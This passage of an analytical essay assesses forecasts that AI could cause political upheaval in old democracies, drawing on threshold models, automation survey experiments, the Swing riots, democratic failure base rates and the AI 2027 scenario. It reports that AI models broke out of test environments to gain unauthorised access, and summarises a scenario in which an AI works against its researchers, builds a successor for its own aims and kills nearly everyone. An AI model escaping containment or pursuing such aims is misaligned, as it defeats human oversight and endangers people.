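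Merton's bank is fictional, but he also gave a real example. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, then took the work that strikes left open, which seemed to confirm the accusation. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared where unions later admitted Black workers, which suggests that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking.

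A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy"; the usual term now is a self-defeating forecast. Jedlička thinks talk of a technological singularity could prevent one if it frightened enough people into stopping work towards it.

A forecaster can allow for such effects by looking for a number that stays correct after people have heard it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an upheaval is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the real chance by a quarter of a point. If p is the published figure in percent, it is correct only when

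p = 10 − p/4

which gives p = 8. If the forecast instead encourages plotters or panic, and each point raises the real chance by a quarter of a point, the equation becomes p = 10 + p/4 and the answer is about 13. Merton's bank is less stable, since two quite different forecasts are correct once people believe them. If everyone expects the bank to survive, it does, and if everyone expects it to fail, it fails.

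Nobody knows the real numbers for the test claim, or even whether the effect would be positive or negative. A warning that machine soldiers could make a coup easier might persuade a parliament to divide command of them, or a president to take control of them before a rival does.

The idea of self-defeating forecasts also gives failed forecasters an excuse, because they can say that their warning prevented the disaster. To accept this, an assessor needs evidence that people heard the warning, acted on it, and thereby removed the cause. The excuse would mostly fail for the population forecast for November 2026, because parents chose smaller families mainly for their own reasons.

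### Why revolts surprise the people in them

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed why it can be very hard to predict when discontent will turn into revolt, even for someone who knows what everybody wants. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone. A cautious person may have a threshold of 80, because arrest is less likely in a large crowd.

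He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the same person still breaks the window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, too little for any opinion poll to detect. Yet newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them.

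Granovetter's general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, that is, when everyone willing to join a riot of that size has already joined.

The spread of thresholds matters even in a crowd of millions, where one person's threshold hardly does. Granovetter also considered a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25% of the crowd. Under his rule, if the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the riot stops at about 4% of the crowd. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins, because the slightly wider spread includes enough people with low thresholds to carry the riot past the point where it would have stalled.

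A crowd that is angrier on average may be less likely to riot. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, each is eager to join once one other person has started, but nobody will go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) contrast this group with Granovetter's original crowd, which is much less keen on average but riots anyway. The model is simplified, since real people see only part of a crowd, change their minds and go home. Even so, it shows that average anger alone is a poor guide to whether people will act.

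Thresholds are also hard to observe, because people hide their opinions. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes the view a person holds privately from the one the person expresses in public. A critic who supports a government that looks secure gains rewards and stays out of trouble, but suffers psychologically from pretending. As the opposition appears to grow, supporting it becomes safer and more rewarding. The people who most dislike pretending switch first, which makes the opposition look larger and persuades others to switch. A government that seemed secure can lose its support within weeks, even if private opinion has barely changed.

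Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left, a CIA study found the country stable and his position very secure. The Soviet Union supported him until his last few weeks in power. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would put it down. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him once his French visa expired. Lenin made a similar mistake early in 1917, when he predicted in a talk in Switzerland, weeks before the tsar fell, that people his age would not live to see the revolution in Russia.

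After a revolution, people reveal grievances they had hidden, and historians can easily make the outcome look inevitable. Kuran's cases show that calm is weak evidence of safety. But he chose revolutions that surprised people, so his cases don't show how often calm countries have revolutions, and most calm countries have stayed calm.

His theory also fits dictatorships better than the countries in the test claim. He defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and democracies hold secret ballots regularly. Voters who hate what AI is doing to them can vote against the government without revealing their opinions. Hidden opinions could matter more among soldiers, officials or company employees, who have careers to protect and cannot vote their superiors out.

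### Telling people about automation

Researchers can't create political upheaval to study it, but they can tell randomly chosen people about automation and compare their political views with those of people who weren't told. Such experiments have had mixed results. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three in 2019. Raising awareness of automation did not reduce opposition to globalisation or increase support for preparing workers, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019).

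Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested whether people ignore the danger because it seems far away. In their study of 2,440 American adults, some read nothing, while others read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates generally produced no more concern than the later ones. Taken together, the messages made people more worried about unemployment, but they did not increase support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

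The experiment found no measurable effect, but it could easily have missed a change of three or four percentage points. If the four groups were about equal in size and the answers were yes or no, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of nearly six points.

A larger study did find effects of about that size. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or none. Among those who read none, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how the other groups differed from this one, in percentage points.

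| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The researchers also offered everyone a choice of petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign. The statements also drew support away from the most one-sided petitions. Battiston and colleagues think this may explain why parties had not made AI a central issue.

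Other experiments suggest that information affects people more when it concerns their own jobs. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. Battiston and colleagues cite another experiment in which workers watched AI perform a main task of their occupation. This changed their support for restricting technology, but not for ordinary redistribution.

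Information can also calm people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about automation and jobs. The findings eased their fears but shifted the policies they wanted in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed before. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Using it did not make them feel more at risk, and they liked the technology better afterwards, but they still became more supportive of progressive social policy.

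Worry about AI might also make people withdraw from politics. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) used a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI would replace labour tended to be less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. In an experiment with 400 Americans, those who read that AI would replace labour reported less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to take part in decisions about AI than those who read that it would create work.

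Another danger, besides revolt, is that people who believe machines will inevitably take over will leave the decisions to companies, which may help make their belief come true. In a statement from LMU, a university in Munich, Granulo suggested telling people that AI's future is not predetermined and that they can shape it through democratic choices.

Opinion is also too divided for one mass movement to form easily. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected a range of economic harms, while 33.5% thought AI would complement workers' skills and benefit firms and consumers, at least in some ways. Another 12% doubted it would have much effect, and 17% were highly uncertain. The pessimists favoured taxing and regulating AI but also limiting immigration, so a politician could direct their anger at foreigners rather than at AI.

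None of these experiments took away anyone's job. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), earlier research links real income losses from trade or automation to support for anti-establishment populist parties. Its own survey in Denmark, India, Britain and the United States found that how feeling threatened by AI relates to people's politics depends on what they value about work. Among workers who value community, a stronger belief that AI would replace their job was modestly correlated with more support for redistribution. People's responses to a few paragraphs in a survey probably tell us little about how they would behave after two years without work.

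### The public reaction in 2026

AI was hardly an election issue when Battiston and colleagues did their survey in 2024. Two years later it had become one, mainly because of data centres. News From The States' *‘We don’t want it’* (2026) describes Springdale, a small town in Pennsylvania where a company wants to build a 47-acre data centre about a hundred feet from a row of houses. Candidates of both parties had to deal with resentment of such projects during the campaign for the American midterm elections.

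Mathis (2026), in *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?*, found both Democrats and Republicans divided over data centers in July. By late August, Turner Lee and West (2026), in *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, wrote about the issue's effect on the future of AI as well as on the elections. ABC News' *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (2026) described opposition growing rapidly in communities across the country.

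Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026) reports that voters in November backed candidates and ballot measures that would block data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) partly credits the issue for the Democrats' victory, and The Week's *Data centers* (2026) counts the industry among the election's big losers. The ballot measures are better evidence of opposition to data centres than the Democrats' victory, because people vote for a party for many reasons but voted on data centres directly in the measures.

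Data centres probably mobilised people more easily than job losses because anyone can see where the harm would come from. Residents know which company wants to build and which officials can refuse permission, but someone turned down for an office job may never learn whether AI was the reason. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the real political backlash to AI has not started yet. If so, the midterms are a poor guide to how people would react to mass unemployment.

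Alarm about AI itself grew in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. His warning also concerned present risks, since both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

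Some of Coxon's former colleagues then spoke up too. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This resembles the process Kuran describes, in which one person's openness makes it easier for others to say what they think. The match is only partial, because employees of both companies had resigned over safety in earlier years without prompting a comparable response.

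In November the campaign spread beyond the companies' own staff. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Unusually, both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster signed it (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

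### Upheaval or ordinary politics

The events of 2026 described here stayed within ordinary constitutional procedure, so they do not amount to political upheaval. Opponents of data centres used elections and ballot measures, Coxon used his right to resign and speak, and Sanders promised a bill. Even a heavy defeat for one party is a normal result of an election.

Protests do not change that judgement, and neither would isolated violence. An attack on a data centre or an executive would be a serious crime, but police and courts could deal with it. Attacks would become part of an upheaval if they spread faster than the authorities could respond, or if a government used them to justify emergency powers that it then refused to give up.

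It is harder to say whether 2026 brought a social singularity. The votes against data centres may change where companies build, and so redirect the deployment of AI. But many of the objections concern water, heat and noise, and people could object to a factory for the same reasons. The reaction to Coxon is closer to what Jedlička means, because it was about the expected arrival of superintelligence. But the promised bill and the UN's appeal have not yet redirected anything.

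The midterms are mildly reassuring about the test claim's constitutional link. People angry about AI had a lawful way to act on it, and the companies' wealth did not stop them from winning. The adoption link also looks a little less certain, since towns that refuse data centres can slow the spread of AI, though companies may build in more willing places or in other countries. Stronger evidence would come from a dispute in which the government badly wanted a data centre, for instance because it feared losing a race with China, and local voters or a court said no. If officials then built it in defiance of a final court ruling, the conflict would have started to move outside ordinary procedure.

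## Comparing the forecast with past upheavals

The outcomes of past conflicts over machines are evidence about how the next one might end. An assessor collects past cases that resemble the forecast, called the reference class, and counts how often the predicted outcome followed, which gives the base rate. The counting is usually easy, and most disagreements are about which cases belong in the class.

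### Which cases count as similar

The choice of class can decide the answer before anyone has counted anything:

| Reference class | Number of cases | What it suggests about upheaval |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Millions | Almost never happens |
| Inventions that changed whole economies, such as printing or steam | A few dozen | Always happens, if one waits a century |
| Machines that took a large group's main income | Dozens at least | Riots sometimes; the government usually survives |
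| Machines that can do most paid work | None | Nothing |
| Long-established rich democracies | About 25 | Very unlikely in any one country and year |

The first class is too broad because it groups AI with minor improvements to everyday tools. The second has more suitable members but no time limit, and almost every country has some kind of upheaval over a hundred years. We need the fourth class, but it has no members.

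The mechanization of farming is the closest precedent for AI taking over most human work. Around 1800, roughly three quarters of American workers worked on farms, and fewer than 2% do today, so machines took over most of the work of 1800. But this took well over a century, and the displaced families found jobs in factories and offices, which AI might take as well.

Working backwards from revolutions can also mislead, because it leaves out places that had the same technology but no revolution. Tracing the Protestant Reformation back to the printing press, for example, leaves out Cologne, an early centre of printing, and most of Italy, which also stayed Catholic.

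A sensible rule is to choose the class of past cases by the causal story, before counting. No past case contains the whole story behind the test claim, but some contain parts of it. Machines have taken people's income, angry crowds have frightened parliaments, and old democracies have faced wars and depressions. An assessor can use a different class for each part, then try a slightly different class and see how much the estimate changes. If it changes tenfold, history is only a weak guide.

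For the first parts of the forecast, economists can do more than count past cases. In a few episodes, geography or luck gave some places more of a new technology than others, so researchers can compare those places almost as if they had run an experiment.

### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Martin Luther attacked the practices of the Catholic Church in 1517, and within decades much of northern Europe had left it. Historians have long argued about whether the press helped cause the break. Towns with presses may have been larger, more literate or more independent, and might have turned Protestant anyway.

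Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, dealt with this by using distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects whether a town gets the technology but can't affect the outcome in any other way. Gutenberg and his assistants kept a monopoly for about a decade, and printing then spread outwards from Mainz roughly in circles. By this method, having a press by 1500 made a town 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The journal version (Rubin 2014) gives 29 points by 1600 as the minimum.

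The method works only if distance from Mainz had no other connection with religion, which is doubtful. Mainz lay among hundreds of small German states and free cities, many of which could choose their own preachers, so nearby towns may have had more freedom as well as more presses. Rubin adjusted for such differences, but nobody can measure all of them. *A time to print, a time to reform*, by Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, used mechanical clocks instead of distance. It found that towns with clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, and that the press again helped Protestantism spread.

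The Reformation spread among people who had leaders and existing complaints, such as the Church's sale of indulgences (remissions of punishment for sin) and the legal privileges of priests. Luther's thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, but in most towns a small group of educated preachers won people over from the pulpit, often with the city council's help.

The number of firms that owned a city's presses mattered too. Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* compared cities by this number. Its sample covers more than 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517, according to Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015). Cities with more printing firms just before the Reformation went on to print more Protestant works, even after allowing for how much they had printed before.

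Printers in the same city often agreed not to compete, but when one of them died, these agreements tended to collapse and new firms moved in. The timing of the deaths was unrelated to Luther, so they changed the amount of competition more or less at random. The link between competition and content remained when competition changed for this reason. On the London School of Economics (LSE) business blog, Dittmar and Seabold add that each extra firm cut a city's book prices by 25%. Cities where Protestant ideas spread most were also more likely to pass laws setting up public schools and welfare services.

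Cologne fits the pattern. CORDIS's *Printing money* describes it as a city where a few publishers dominated and dissenting opinions faced more censorship. If a few companies control the AI systems that people get their news from, open revolt may become less likely, but that control would also help anyone who wanted to seize power.

The Reformation's record includes violence as well as schools. Peasants rose across much of Germany between 1524 and 1526, and the Thirty Years' War, fought partly over religion, began in 1618, after Rubin's last measurement. Whether the Reformation is judged a reform or a catastrophe therefore depends a good deal on the year the assessment ends.

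### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence on lost work comes from English farms. Before mechanisation, labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks with a flail, and this could provide half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying the machines. The wave of unrest that followed was the largest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking across 45 counties in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing".

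In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, added farm surveys, and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one. So machines roughly doubled the risk, but almost three quarters of the parishes with machines had no riots.

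Farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, but they had been no calmer than other parishes before the machines spread.

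This method gives about 6.5 extra riots for each recorded machine, while the simple comparison gives less than 0.4. The gap is probably so wide because most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Labourers attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these (11%) had advertised one. If the records include about 11% of machines everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and each real machine led to roughly 0.7 extra riots, which is still large given that the average parish had 0.3.

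Machines caused more unrest where labourers had no other way to support themselves. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, where displaced labourers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples.

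Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also played a part. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire. In a post for LSE, he and Caprettini recommend that a modern government provide welfare and alternative work for displaced workers rather than slow the technology down.

### From riots to the Reform Act

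The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. In June 1832 Parliament changed its own electoral rules for the first time in nearly two centuries, though in early 1831 it might have seemed that the labourers had achieved nothing.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, examined whether the riots helped. General elections happened to take place both before the riots peaked, in the summer of 1830, and after, in the spring of 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck located 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies.

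Each nearby riot raised the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for their earlier results. The average Whig share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. By this estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. Aidt and Franck call this about half of the increase, though on these figures it is closer to two fifths. Their other methods give estimates two to five times as large.

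The comparison passes two checks. If the riots had merely broken out in places that already leaned towards the Whigs, they would also predict the result of the 1830 election, but they do not. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, so voters seem to have reacted to what they saw near home.

Reform could still have failed several times. The bill first passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301, and the House of Lords later rejected it. It became law only after more unrest, when the king promised to create enough new lords to carry it. The act roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The new voters were people with property, and the labourers who had rioted still could not vote.

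The study draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which explains why a threatened elite might share power when it could offer money instead. Rioters can seldom stay organised for long, and everyone knows a ruler may cancel higher wages once they have gone home. The right to vote is much harder to take back. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report the same pattern in other European countries in the nineteenth century and in Africa more recently in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

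This depends on the elite believing that a revolt might succeed. In 1831 soldiers could suppress scattered labourers, but nobody could be sure what would happen if the towns joined in. Machine soldiers would remove that doubt, so the Reform Act gives more reason for hope about the early years of automation than about the later ones.

### Robots, phones and elections

Voters in modern democracies have an easier way to protest. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studies elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure to robots, it estimates which occupations they would probably have had in the labour market before automation, then combines this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. A person's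 present job is a poor measure of exposure, since robots may already have pushed them out of a factory and into a warehouse.

People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration, cultural attitudes and worries about status. They were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence it. In an earlier working paper, *We Were The Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) used robot adoption in other countries as the instrument. They reasoned that if Spanish and Swedish factories buy robots in the same years, the cause is probably better robots and not Spanish politics. The instrument would give misleading results if something else, such as cheap imports, hit the same industries in all these countries at once.

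It isn't obvious why people who lose out to machines should turn right, when left-wing parties usually promise more redistribution. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspected the decline of trade unions was part of the reason. Anelli and co-authors later studied 15 countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved from unionised industries to others. So automation may weaken the organisations that once turned such grievances into demands for higher wages. Colantone is more hopeful. He pointed out to Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so there is at least something to redistribute, whereas competition from imports has ruined whole districts.

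The mobile internet is a closer parallel to printing. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with data on the spread of mobile broadband between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell as coverage grew, but only where the state did not censor the internet. Among those countries, it fell more where the state censored newspapers and television. To rule out other explanations, they used differences in how often lightning strikes, because lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of networks. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as coverage grew and populist opposition parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not.

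Some of this distrust was deserved. After real corruption scandals, people in regions with mobile broadband became more likely to think their government corrupt. A forecaster who treats every fall in trust as a step towards collapse would count this as damage, but it may equally be voters scrutinising their government as they should.

### Grievance, organisation and what the comparisons miss

New technology made unrest or protest voting more likely in each of these episodes, mainly where people already had a grievance and some way to act on it together. For example, German towns had preachers, and English labourers saw neighbouring villages revolt. The result was often reform, and none of the modern cases brought down a constitution.

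The size of the effects is harder to apply to AI. These studies compare places or people that had more of a technology with others that had less, so they don't measure effects that everybody shared. The Swing riots spread from village to village along the roads, and some parishes without machines probably rioted because of machines elsewhere. The comparison counts those riots as part of the normal level of rioting, so the doubling may well understate the machines' total effect on the country.

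There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers choose famous episodes of unrest and rarely study technologies that caused none. Caprettini and Voth say that unrest caused by technological unemployment has been rare so far, and they list reasons why their own case was unusually prone to it. Threshing was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most counties, the change was fast, and the machines created no skilled jobs to replace the ones they destroyed.

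Those features make the threshing machine a better model for AI than most inventions, but still a weak one. Labourers lost one kind of work for part of the year. Some could move to a town, and farmers needed all of them again at harvest. If AI took the jobs in the town as well, the parishes far from industry would be a better guide, though the anger could be greater than it was even there. But workers would also have no equivalent of the labourers' power to disrupt the harvest. The evidence cannot show which of these changes would matter more, because in every case somebody still needed the labour of the people who lost work.

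The Depression of the 1930s is a rough test of how mass unemployment affects democracies of different ages. At the worst point about a quarter of American workers had no job, and in Germany the share was probably higher. The Weimar Republic, fourteen years old, gave way to Hitler in 1933. The United States, Britain and Sweden kept their constitutions and changed their economic policies. Older democracies seem to be tougher, but the comparison with a singularity is limited because the jobs lost in the Depression came back within a decade, and no machine of the time could do them.

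### How often old democracies fall

The test claim is about long-established democracies, so an assessor needs to know how often they fail without AI. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi tracked the world's democracies from 1950 to 1990. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where the army took power in 1976 and income per person was $6,055 in 1985 prices, or roughly $18,000 today. Above that income, 32 democracies existed for a combined 736 years, and none fell.

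A record without failures does not mean the risk is zero. If each democracy had a 1 in 1,000 risk of failing each year, there would be a 48% chance of no failures in 736 years. Even with a risk of 1 in 250, the chance would be about 5%. So the record rules out high risks but does not distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

The record also now has an apparent exception. V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg that asks experts to rate every country's institutions, has classed Hungary as an "electoral autocracy" since 2018, when its income was about twice Argentina's old level. Hungary had been a democracy for only 28 years, so it falls outside the test claim. It probably would not have counted anyway, because the test claim covers only rulers who hold power by means the constitution forbids, and Hungary's governing party rewrote the constitution legally after winning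 a two-thirds majority in 2010. Using V-Dem's count as the base rate for the test claim would therefore mix two definitions of failure.

The age threshold raises the same problem as the income threshold. The test claim requires fifty years of elected government, and since 1950 no rich democracy that old has clearly fallen. But Chile had elected its presidents for 41 years when the army seized power in 1973, and Venezuela had held competitive elections for more than forty years before V-Dem reclassified it as an autocracy in the 2000s. Both would meet the age requirement if it were forty years. The choice of fifty is arbitrary, so these near misses deserve some weight.

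Counting only the countries that are rich and democratic now understates the risk of democratic collapse, since by definition they have survived. A fairer method starts with the roughly twenty countries that had elected governments in 1950 and were about as rich as Italy, and follows them forward. Two of them, Chile and Uruguay, lost their democracies in 1973. That makes two failures in roughly 1,500 country-years, or 1 in 750.

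France in 1958 might be a third case. Rebellious officers had seized Algiers and Corsica and were threatening to land troops in Paris, so parliament handed power to Charles de Gaulle, who replaced the constitution after a referendum. That was plainly a political upheaval, though the country stayed democratic. Counting it raises the rate to 1 in 500.

Starting in 1950 also leaves out war between great powers. The French Third Republic had lasted almost seventy years when Germany invaded in 1940 and parliament voted to give full powers to Marshal Pétain. The German army overran several other old democracies that spring. If a race to superintelligence ended in a war on that scale, the quiet decades since 1950 would be the wrong reference class. They may be too reassuring even without a war. In its 2025 report, V-Dem warned of rapid democratic decline in the United States, one of the world's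 oldest democracies.

### The risk without AI

A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for each country is a reasonable working figure. It is somewhat lower than the rate for the class of 1950 because today's old democracies are richer and have lasted longer. Like every probability attached to the test claim, it is an illustration. The risk is small for one country in one year, but it adds up across many countries over ten years.

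Suppose there are 25 such democracies, each with an independent 0.1% risk of falling in any given year. The decade from 2035 to 2045 then contains 250 country-years. The chance that all of them survive is 0.999^250, or about 78%, so the chance that at least one falls is about 22%, even without AI. The table shows how this chance changes with the annual risk.

| Annual risk for each country | Chance that at least one of 25 falls in ten years |
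|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | 63% |
| 1 in 500 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5% |

These figures would be lower if the same war or crash brought down several democracies together. If democracies fell only in groups of five, for example, an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 for each country would give only a 5% chance that any fell in the decade. If countries fell independently, starting the count at the end of 2026 instead of 2035 would raise the chance of at least one fall by 2045 to about 38%.

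A forecaster who gives the test claim a 25% chance may therefore sound alarmed while saying almost nothing about AI, because the background chance is already 22%. If AI doubled the annual risk to 1 in 500, the chance would rise to 39%. If a democracy did then fall, that alone would be weak evidence that AI had raised the risk, because such an event is only about 1.8 times as likely if AI doubles the risk as if it has no effect.

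The claim would be a better test if it required at least *two* of the 25 to fall within the decade. The chance of that is under 3% at the background rate and about 9%, more than three times as high, if AI doubles the risk. The forecast would be less likely to come true, but its success would be much harder to attribute to ordinary bad luck.

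## Writing scenarios and putting probabilities on them

No machines have ever done most paid work, so past upheavals cannot show how such machines might bring down a government. Forecasters try to fill this gap with scenarios, which are stories of how events could go. A forecast, by contrast, gives a probability for an outcome that an independent person could check. People easily confuse the two because a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

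### What scenarios are for

The best-known recent scenario about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released it that April. It describes, often month by month, how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The team aimed for accuracy and promised prizes for the best rival scenarios. They called the task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go, but thought it worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to play through a war over Taiwan.

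Writing a full story forces people to fill in steps that they could skip in a general claim. Someone who says only that AI will concentrate power doesn't have to decide who gives the AI its orders, what the courts do about it or why the company's employees go along. Making these choices can show that a step is missing, or that an outcome is easier to reach than it looked. A full story also gives critics specific claims to dispute.

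The team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the team thought this stage could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than described.

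In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo had already written a shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. That is a good record, but so many people predict the future of AI that a few will do well by luck.

### One committee, two endings

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to help with AI research. By early 2026 these systems make the company's algorithms improve 50% faster. In January 2027 a new system triples the speed. The company keeps it for internal use, but China steals it a month later. By September a still newer system does a year of algorithmic research every week, and researchers find signs that it is working against them. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. The government then joins the company's managers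 on an oversight committee, which must decide whether to keep using the system.

In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The AI designs a successor to serve its own aims, politicians come to depend on its advice, and in 2030 a later system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers build systems whose reasoning they can read, the President transfers rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, and the United States and China eventually make a deal. The committee keeps America's 2028 election mostly fair by giving both parties equal access to its AI.

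So two people changing their votes would make the difference between extinction and prosperity. The team first wrote the disastrous ending, which seemed most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. Presenting both endings therefore does not imply that the team considered them equally likely.

The hopeful ending is more useful than the disastrous one for thinking about political upheaval. Americans keep their elections, but a small committee that nobody elected as a body could end them. The test claim would probably still be false in that world, because no ruler has openly broken the constitution. In the disastrous ending, the claim would be true because the voters are killed, which has little to do with who does paid work.

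### Critics and revisions

Some of the sharpest disagreement came from people who worked on the forecast. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the part about timing, had expected AI to take about three times as long to outperform the best human programmers as the other forecasters predicted.

A blogger who writes as titotal criticized the forecast's mathematics in June 2025. The forecast relied partly on "time horizons", the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so the time horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes four months, that happens after 40 months, whether AI starts with tasks of one minute or one hour. The starting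 point, which researchers can measure, therefore matters much less than the assumed acceleration, which had little data to support it.

The team later corrected a graph that had not come from its model, and updates in July 2025 made its median date for superhuman programming a year and a half later. In November 2025 it added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for human-level AI, while its medians were somewhat later. Both can be true. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85% chance that the event happens in another year or never. The title made it easy to mistake 2027 for the team's central estimate.

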